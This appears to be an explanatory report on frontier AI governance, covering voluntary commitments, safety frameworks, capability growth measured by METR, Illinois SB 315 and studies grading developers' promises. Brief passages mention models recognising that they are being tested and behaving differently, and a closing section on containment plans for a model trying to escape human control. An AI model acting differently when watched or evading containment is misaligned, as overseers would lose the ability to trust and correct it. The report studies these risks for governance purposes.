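# The gap between frontier AI capability and the industry's informal governance

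## What governs frontier AI, and where the gaps lie

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A frontier developer is a company that trains them. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any system that is no more than a year behind the best on broad capability tests. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, reports that nearly 90 percent of the most notable AI models in 2024 came from industry, so private companies mostly decide what to train and when to release it.

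Formal governance consists of statutes, regulations and court orders, which a public authority can enforce, while informal governance consists of rules that a company adopts without being legally required to. Frontier developers are subject to some formal rules, such as California's SB 53, but they still write much of the detail themselves on when a model is too dangerous to release, or how it should answer a worried patient.

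### The informal instruments

Most of those texts belong to one of five kinds.

- The White House voluntary commitments (21 July 2023) are eight promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, on subjects such as testing before release, public reporting of capabilities and limits, and the protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, without which it cannot run).
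- The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (21 May 2024) are promises by sixteen companies to assess severe risks and to publish a safety framework.
- Safety frameworks (the first dates from September 2023) are developers' published policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards; the level at which stronger safeguards fall due is a capability threshold.
- Behaviour specifications (OpenAI's Model Spec first appeared in 2024, and Anthropic published its present constitution for Claude in January 2026) are developers' published texts on how their models should behave.
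- System cards (Anthropic had issued one for its model Claude Opus 4.6 by February 2026) are developers' reports on the test results, behaviour and risks of a particular model.

Governments were involved in only two of these. The Biden administration secured the 2023 commitments and published them in a fact sheet, archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet contains no penalty for a company that breaks a promise, but the administration pledged to follow up with an executive order and bipartisan legislation. When eight more companies joined that September, officials wrote in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises were a bridge to government action. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS similarly said in CNAS's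 *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding regulation.

The Seoul text is more demanding. In AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promises to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below them. But each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Again, there is no penalty for breaking the commitments. More organisations have signed since, and the UK government added their names to its own copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025.

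An earlier British pledge gives some idea of what happens when a company does not deliver. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, the responsible ministry told Computer Weekly that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

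Safety frameworks are entirely the developers' own work. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls the reasoning that a company gives itself an incentive to build safeguards quickly if its own policy says that training a model with a certain capability is unsafe without them. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy.

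Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance. No one outside Anthropic has a vote. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

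Some of those changes were small clarifications, but the February 2026 rewrite changed what Anthropic commits to. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, analysts at the research organisation GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but they worried that other developers would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

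The company also handles breaches of the policy internally. Staff can report suspected noncompliance anonymously, and the company investigates and updates its board every quarter. It must tell the board if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, and it may tell the public. In October 2024 Anthropic published a short list of its own lapses, including a round of evaluations that finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had produced better tests and judged the risk minimal, which is plausible. It then extended the interval to six months. A three-day delay matters little, but the same organisation wrote the rule, found the breach, judged how serious it was and amended the rule, and outsiders could not tell whether the list was complete.

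Behaviour specifications follow a looser procedure. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any OpenAI employee can comment or propose a change, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final text. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and several Claude models among its contributors. Neither company claims that its models already behave as described. OpenAI usually aims the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of present behaviour, and *Claude’s Constitution* warns that Claude's conduct "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Anthropic promises to be open about departures, for example in system cards, which it also writes. When OpenAI finds that training has taught a model something contrary to the Model Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the model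 or the spec.

### Three gaps

People who complain that AI governance is behind, or broken, may have any of three quite different problems in mind.

The timing gap is the lag between a new capability and a binding rule that covers it. Suppose a developer releases a model that can break into a water company's control systems without human help, and the first statute on such models takes effect two years later. Until then, the developer can skip every safety test without breaking any AI law.

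The conduct gap is the difference between what a company promised and what it did. For example, a developer might promise outside testers thirty days with every new model, then give them only four days as a rival's launch approaches.

The behaviour gap is the difference between what a behaviour specification prescribes and what the model does. For example, a specification may require the model to admit uncertainty about medicines, yet the model gives a patient a wrong dose with complete confidence. This can happen without anyone at the company breaking a promise. OpenAI gives four reasons for such departures: training can lag behind revisions to the specification; training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour; no training covers every situation that arises in real use; and a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then fail in new situations.

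Closing one of these gaps does little to close the others. A legislature could pass a law on models that can hack a month before the first one appears, and require every developer to keep its testing promises, but if it hired no inspectors, testers would still get four days instead of the promised thirty. If a developer did allow the full thirty days, testers could spend them all on hacking and never ask about medicines, and the model would go on inventing doses. A model can also follow its specification exactly even though its developer skipped the promised tests.

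Lowering the standard is also an easy way to close the conduct gap and the behaviour gap. A company that promises only four days of testing and gives four has no conduct gap. If it rewrites its specification to match whatever the model does, it has no behaviour gap either. A narrow gap is therefore a good sign only if the promise or specification hasn't changed, or if someone has checked what changed.

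A single document can cover both a company's conduct and its models' behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec is mostly about models, but it also contains promises about the company. For instance, OpenAI promises never to use standing instructions to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. If it did, the company would be in breach even if the model followed its instructions perfectly.

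### The layers between the chips and the user

The deployment stack is the set of layers between hardware and user. For example, a hospital might offer patients a chatbot that it bought from a software firm. The firm built the chatbot on a frontier developer's model, which runs in a cloud company's data centre.

| Layer | What it contains | Who controls it here |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Processors, buildings, power supply | The cloud company |
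| Training run and weights | The training data and process, and the model that results | The frontier developer |
| Model service | The running model, with the filters and monitoring around it | The frontier developer |
| Applications and agents | The chatbot, the records it can search, the actions it can take | The software firm, and the hospital where it can change settings |
| The company's decisions | What to test, when to release, which safeguards to require | The frontier developer's executives and board |

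If the chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, the fault may lie in the model's weights, or the developer may have replaced the model behind the service. The software firm's system prompt (standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model before the user's input) may have called for short answers without caveats, or the firm may have connected an out-of-date list of medicines. The developer's executives may even have known of the weakness and released the model anyway. The hospital can see little beyond the chatbot's answer and its own contract.

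Both OpenAI and Anthropic have rules for whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. Askell and colleagues call the software firm in this example an operator and the patient a user. OpenAI calls the firm a developer, which is confusing because the firm hasn't trained any models. OpenAI lets the firm change many default behaviours, such as tone and length, but not remove the hard safety rules.

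A behaviour specification covers less of the chatbot than a hospital manager might expect. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access Claude models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, so a hospital using a specialised model could not assume that the public text applied. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company, such as the software firm, is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model it uses.

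Some risks arise from internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before release. A model working on the developer's own code can cause harm there, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its hardware and governance practices as well as its digital systems.

### Transparency, verification and enforcement

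Transparency means publishing a claim, verification means checking it, and enforcement means acting on the result. Suppose the developer behind the hospital's chatbot announces that outside experts tested its model for thirty days. The announcement is transparency. Verification is an inspector reading the access logs, interviewing the testers and finding that they had four days. Enforcement is a regulator then fining the company, or a board halting the release.

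The informal instruments are strongest on transparency. System cards and safety frameworks disclose a great deal, and a false statement in them can at least be challenged. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication alone can earn well-founded trust, because many of the details that matter are confidential for good reasons, others need an expert to interpret them, and self-assessment by companies has a poor record in other industries. GovAI similarly finds the reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 useful but still largely reliant on self-reporting.

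Verification on its own has limits too. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not of whether the outcome was safe. Under certain conditions, it also provides for outside experts to criticise its risk reports publicly, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. A reviewer could find a serious fault and have no power to stop a deployment. Enforcement without verification is no better, since a regulator that can impose large fines but cannot check companies' claims can punish only breaches that companies admit or journalists uncover.

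### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single method covers all three gaps or every layer of the stack. The evidence comes in several kinds, each suited to a different question.

- Theories of regulation, set beside the dates of models and statutes, bear on the timing gap. Why do binding rules arrive late, and how late?
- Studies of company documents can answer what developers promised, how precisely, and whether they published what they said they would. They cannot reach what happened off the page.
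- Controlled tests put a model in a chosen situation and compare its output with the specification. How often does it depart from the text, and under what conditions? Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change its behaviour and so spoil the comparison.
- Incident reports answer what went wrong in a particular case, and sometimes at which layer. They are a poor guide to how common such cases are, because nobody knows how many go unreported.
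- Statutes and the records of regulators and courts answer what an authority can compel a developer to do, and whether it has ever done so.
- Inspection from inside can answer whether a company's practice matches its public account. It includes audits, in which an independent party checks claims and practices against a stated standard using non-public information, and the work of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer with access to its internal systems. How much either can establish depends on what the company lets them see.
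- Engineering work on verification asks what an outsider could establish without taking the company's word. Which model did the developer train, which one is answering the patient now, and what instructions was it given? One tool is attestation, a signed statement by hardware that identifies the software it is running.

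## Why capability grows faster than binding rules

Scholars of technology described the timing gap long before frontier models existed. Their two main explanations are Collingridge's dilemma, which concerns knowledge and power, and the pacing problem, which concerns speed.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the dilemma of control in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government can easily change a technology's course early on, but it knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The early ignorance is hard to avoid because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, young technologies are still changing, and their effects show only after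 people have deployed them widely and built them into economic life.

Technology gets harder to control over time because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. A hospital that has just started trying a chatbot can easily drop it. Three years later, the hospital may have cut its telephone staff and rebuilt its appointment system around the chatbot, so a ban would leave patients with nobody to ring. Publishing a model's weights is an extreme case, because nobody can recall the copies.

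Collingridge thought technology could still be controlled. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma far more than his remedies, which mostly come down to making decisions that are easy to reverse. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer low fixed costs where nobody knows how much harm a mistake would do, and to continue monitoring a technology after adopting it. He also listed signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. Data centres fit that list well, but a model that runs on the developer's own servers fits it less well because the developer can change or withdraw it within hours.

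*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption that a technology's effects are hard to know early looks doubtful for frontier AI, because developers test for some dangerous capabilities before release. These tests give developers some early knowledge that the government lacks.

### The pacing problem and soft law

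The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can respond. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) credits the legal scholar Gary Marchant with an influential statement of it in 2011. Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists speed as one of several obstacles to regulating AI. AI also cuts across industries and the jurisdictions of many agencies, and some worries about it, such as mass unemployment, fall outside the remit of agencies that regulate technology. AI's future is uncertain, and governments fear that early rules would handicap their own companies against foreign rivals.

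Marchant proposes soft law, meaning codes of conduct, private standards, certification schemes and other instruments that set expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. Most informal governance of frontier developers is soft law. Organizations can adopt and revise it quickly, try several versions at once and apply it across borders. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, also calls soft law the second-best option, because legislatures move slowly and rarely repeal what they pass.

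Marchant acknowledges that only responsible companies comply with soft law, that vague wording makes compliance hard to measure, and that a code can make it look as though someone is dealing with a problem when nobody is. As a partial remedy, he suggests indirect enforcement, such as insurers refusing to cover companies that ignore a code or business partners insisting on certification. He also expects some soft law to "harden" into statute once people have experience with it. That is happening with safety frameworks, which began as voluntary documents and will become a legal duty for the largest developers on 1 January 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

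His 2019 forecast has held up only partly. He expected no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, except perhaps after a disaster. Congress has still not passed such a law. The European Commission chose guidelines over new rules in April 2018, but it proposed its AI Act three years later without a disaster prompting it.

### The clocks

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, which times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually works several times faster than the person.

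METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon of AI models has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019. The doubling time has been shorter recently, at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives a doubling time of about 4.2 months since late 2024 for METR's later trend.

Other groups have found a similar acceleration in hacking tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models then beat both trends. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found slower doubling on its own hacking tasks, at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are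 doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement for those duties, more than five years after the proposal. Well within that period, the time horizon in METR's table rose roughly ninetyfold, from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

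American states started later. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027 (DLA Piper, 2026).

### A worked example from Illinois

SB 315, which Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty starts at least 544 days after the signing, on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

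If task length doubles every *d* days, it grows over that wait by a factor of 2 to the power 544/*d*. At METR's long-run rate, 544/196.5 is 2.77 doublings, or about 7 times longer tasks. At four months (122 days) it is 4.46 doublings, or about 22 times. A model that could manage one-hour tasks on the day of the signing would have successors that manage seven-hour or 22-hour tasks by the time audits begin. The answer depends heavily on which trend one picks:

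| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 544 days |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking tasks since 2019, from The Decoder | 9.8 months | 3.5 times |
| METR, full series since 2019 | 196.5 days | 7 times |
| Lyptus, hacking tasks since 2024, from The Decoder | 5.7 months | 9 times |
| AISI, hacking tasks since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 14 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 18 times |
| Later METR trend, rounded from the 4.2 months in Help Net Security | 4 months | 22 times |
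| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | about 70 times |

These figures assume that the trend continues, which it may not. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing spending. The measurements are also uncertain. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results.

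Task length also does not measure risk. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are tidier than real work and that horizons differ widely between fields. A model might do the equivalent of a working week of database repair without endangering anyone, while another gives a short, dangerous answer about a pathogen. The Illinois calculation shows how much models may change before the first audit, but not how much more harm they could do.

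### What governments cannot see

The speed of AI progress would matter less if governments could anticipate it. To write a rule against dangerous hacking ability, officials need to know what current models can do, whether their safeguards work and what better ones would cost. Developers learn much of this from their own tests, often before release, but officials usually have to rely on what developers publish.

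This dependence has grown as companies have taken over the field. Industry produced 60 percent of notable models in 2023 and a much larger share in 2024, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. The center sees a split between those with the authority to make rules and those with the ability to build models. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 study by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the think tank Chatham House, similarly finds that private companies control most of the relevant data on capabilities and failures.

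Stanford's AI Index found that almost every leading developer reports its capability results in detail, but that reporting on matters such as safety and fairness is patchy (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). So the Index relies instead on incident databases, which grew from 233 reports in 2024 to 362 in 2025. These databases record harm after it has happened, so they give officials the late knowledge that Collingridge described.

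According to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws that software makers did not yet know about. In spring 2026 the company chose to give the model only to a limited group of organisations, so that they could strengthen their defences. Just Security objects that no regulator could have required this decision or prevented the opposite one.

Even with full access, officials would need experts to interpret what they see. Wilkinson and colleagues find that private investment in AI far exceeds what states can raise, and that the United Nations lacks the technical capacity and speed to keep up. An agency without its own experts must either wait for outside researchers, which delays the rule further, or ask the companies it regulates for help, which gives them influence over the rule.

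### Why restraint is costly for one firm alone

Competition gives companies a reason to move fast even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Suppose two firms are about to release models, and each can either finish its safety tests or skip them to launch sooner. In the invented payoffs below, the first number in each cell is firm A's, the second is firm B's, and higher is better.

| | B finishes its tests | B skips them |
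|---|---|---|
| **A finishes its tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips them** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B finishes its tests, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. So whatever B does, A does better by skipping, and the same is true of B. Both skip and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to the argument Anthropic gave for no longer promising to hold its standard whatever its rivals did.

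A binding rule can change the outcome by fining firms that skip testing. If the fine is 2 and certain, it lowers the payoffs for skipping from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 0, so testing becomes the better choice in every case. If inspectors catch only some offenders, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed 1, the amount a firm gains by skipping. A fine of 2 is therefore enough only if inspectors catch more than half of offenders.

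Some evidence suggests that the real race is tight. Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, rates models with Elo points, as in chess. Zweifel-Keegan reports that 97 points separated the top four models in 2023 and fewer than 25 do now. Under the standard Elo formula, the top model would have beaten the fourth in about 64 percent of votes in 2023 and would beat it in fewer than 54 percent now. With leads this small, a company could lose first place after even a short delay.

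The table is simplified, though. Real firms deal with each other repeatedly, have reputations to protect, and have some customers who will pay for a safer product. Anthropic, for example, did hold back Mythos. Still, the table helps explain why a developer might welcome a law that also binds its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the Daily Herald.

Competition between countries has the same structure, but there is no world government to impose the fine. Wilkinson and colleagues see little incentive for the United States to restrict its industry by treaty, while China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential model weights to outsiders.

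### Tests that wear out

A law that requires safeguards for models above some level of ability needs a way to measure that ability. Legislators could name a test and a pass mark, but once every new model gets nearly full marks, the test can no longer be used to distinguish between them.

Capability tests now become outdated within months. METR released its enlarged set of 228 tasks on 29 January 2026, with twice as many long tasks as before. On 8 May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI had a similar problem with its hacking tasks. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest ones, according to Help Net Security, even though AISI capped how much text the models could process on each task. Without the cap, the researchers could not have calculated a reliable time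 horizon. If SB 315 had named either set of tasks, the test would have been outdated before the governor signed the bill.

Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by not naming tests. SB 315 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and leaves developers to define the capability thresholds. Just Security makes a related criticism of the EU's Act, which requires developers to reduce serious risks but does not specify by how much. Such wording stays usable as tests change, but it leaves the hardest decisions to company documents, so the standard can remain informal even when the law is in force.

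### Political choice

Some of the delay is political. In the United States, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required companies to report their largest training runs and share their safety measures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety evaluations and a means of shutting models down. In Congress, bills such as the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026 have stalled in committee. Just Security blames partisanship, the fear of losing to China, and disagreement over whether federal law should override state laws.

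Biden's order arrived in time, but the next administration revoked it, so the pacing problem cannot explain its loss. Other governments have made similar choices. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the EU has moved from safety towards competitiveness under pressure from industry, and the British government promised to regulate AI but turned to attracting American investment.

### The case against early rules

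Slow legislation also has serious defenders. Marchant recounts that in 2018 witnesses told a House of Lords committee that very specific legislation can be almost out of date by the time it is enacted. The committee concluded that general AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage. If Parliament had passed a detailed AI statute that year anyway, its drafters would probably have been thinking of driverless cars and credit scoring rather than a chatbot that writes software on request. Companies would have built departments around the wrong rules, and those departments would have resisted any change.

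If regulation is nearly permanent, as Thierer argues, such mistakes do more harm. California, New York and Illinois all use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models will fall outside all three laws until each legislature amends its own.

A company can correct its own rules much faster than a state can correct a law. Anthropic has revised its safety policy frequently, while under SB 315 the state's first report recommending changes to the law is not due until 1 January 2029. A company can also apply its policy wherever it trains or sells a model.

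Existing law still applies to developers in the meantime. A patient harmed by a chatbot can already sue, and even without an AI statute, a court can decide whether the company took reasonable care. Marchant suggests that a company's failure to follow a voluntary standard could be evidence of carelessness. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, could also act against a company that publicly commits to a code and then breaks it. General law develops case by case, so nobody has to predict the technology.

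These are good reasons not to write detailed technical requirements early, but weaker reasons to postpone duties to report incidents or admit inspectors, which do not require anyone to foresee the next model. Those duties would also give governments the knowledge that opponents of early regulation say they lack. A company that can revise a rule in weeks can weaken it just as quickly, as GovAI feared other developers would do after Anthropic's rewrite. General law mostly applies after an injury, when the victim has to prove the cause, and no damages award can compensate for a catastrophe. The Federal Trade Commission also needs a clear promise to enforce, so companies that promise little face little risk of enforcement.

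Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to reverse. An early law with an expiry date or a regular review would follow this advice. Waiting may not, because the technology becomes more entrenched in the meantime.

### Unavoidable and chosen delay

Any government would need some time to make binding rules. Some harms appear only once millions of people use a system, and legislators should hear from the people a rule will affect. New duties also need people to carry them out. SB 315 requires auditors to have experience with specialists in frontier-model safety, and Levi and colleagues note that the later start gives developers time to build compliance programmes.

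The history of SB 315 roughly shows how much of its delay was of this kind. It began in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans. The Senate replaced the entire text and passed the new version on 21 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The General Assembly adopted it eight days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July. The wait for audits is almost twelve times as long as the 46 days between the Senate vote and the signature, though Illinois could copy much of the law from California and New York.

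The Act takes effect 179 days into that wait, and the audit duty begins 365 days later. In that extra year alone, task length would grow about 3.6-fold at METR's long-run rate, or eightfold if it doubles every four months. Training auditors may take some of that year, but the legislature could have started with a narrower audit in 2027 and widened it later.

Governments act quickly after a crisis, which also suggests that much ordinary delay is a matter of priorities. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the international nuclear safety norms that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Experts had long understood the risks in both cases, but the disasters weakened political resistance. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that rules made in a crisis may still be bad, and that they work best where institutions and expertise already exist.

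Governments could shorten other parts of the delay without waiting for a disaster. They can hire their own experts, fine firms that skip tests, and require companies to disclose what they know. They have less control over how quickly a test becomes outdated, although funding new test tasks would help. Rivalry between states is even harder to address, since neither the United States nor China can impose a rule on the other.

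## What studies of company documents have found

While binding rules lag behind, the main standard for a developer's conduct is its own written promises. Several groups have graded companies by comparing these promises with what the companies publish about their practice, and most of the grades are poor. A poor grade can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing it, and it is often impossible to tell which from documents alone.

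### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) conducted the most direct test of a set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which signed a year after the first group. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count.

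Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent. They call this substantial agreement, though two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team settled the other 117 items by discussion and published every score with a justification, so companies can see why they missed a point.

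The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (76.7 percent) and Microsoft (73.3 percent). Apple came last with 13.3 percent.

The companies did best on the commitment to develop watermarks and other ways of showing that AI made a picture or recording, averaging 92.2 percent. But half of them make no audio or image models and got the points because the commitment didn't apply to them. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

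The worst-kept commitment was to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, and the lower figure fits their other numbers. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had the highest scores, with two points each, and eleven companies earned none. Amazon and Google must therefore have earned one point each, which brings the total to eight points, or 16.7 percent.

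A company that scored zero on this commitment may still protect its model weights well, because it has good reason not to publish a description of its defences. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that for each of the three indicators at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it has a programme against insider threats, and that fact alone seems unlikely to help an attacker. The other companies could probably disclose as much without weakening their security.

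Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing, so Meta got the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

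An earlier and much less formal check by *MIT Technology Review* found a similar pattern. On the first anniversary of the commitments, the magazine asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws.

Neither exercise shows that the commitments changed anything. Every company in the 2025 study reported its models' capabilities, but companies advertise those anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business already fitted the commitments better, rather than because it signed earlier. Measuring the effect of signing would require scoring what the same companies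 were publishing before July 2023.

### Grading by panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a larger and more opinionated exercise. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. They organised this evidence under 37 indicators in six categories. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in the categories they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each category, then averaged the six category grades.

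The highest grade was a C+, which Anthropic got with a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's grade is a C in the table of results but a C+ in the text. It should be a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the institute evidently rounds down, since Anthropic's 2.66 would otherwise have been a B-.

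The companies did best on information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+, and worst on existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company got higher than a D+ on existential safety.

The reviewers' comments are more informative than the letter grades. For the flagship models in the Index, no company had run a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost no company had truly independent experts review its safety evaluations. OpenAI's framework lets its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. Four of the nine companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had no safety framework.

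Small differences in the scores mean little. If one of three reviewers gives a category an F instead of a C, the category's average falls by 0.67, about two steps on the scale. The gap between the overall scores of OpenAI and Google DeepMind is only 0.27. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or disagreement among the reviewers.

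Comparisons between editions need similar care. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the summer edition, which also had a new reviewer and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its model Grok to produce sexual images of children. A change in the rubric can therefore lower a company's grade for conduct that an earlier edition would not have examined in the same way. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the survey.

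### Narrower rubrics

GuideLight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees, asked in August 2026 whether companies could contain a model that tried to escape their control. It used five companies' public reports to grade them on six practices. According to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*, the practices include how companies contain their models, how well they monitor them and how far they let third parties review their work. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. Google got some credit for having a plan but lost points because it had not yet put its latest safety plans into effect.

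One of GuideLight's criteria is whether a company has published a containment plan. Inc. Russia describes this as a protocol, written in advance, that a company activates when it detects a model trying to get around human control. The plan should specify which of the model's permissions the company will revoke, who may continue working with the model and on what conditions, and when to shut it down completely. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest on this criterion, although Anthropic tied for first place overall.

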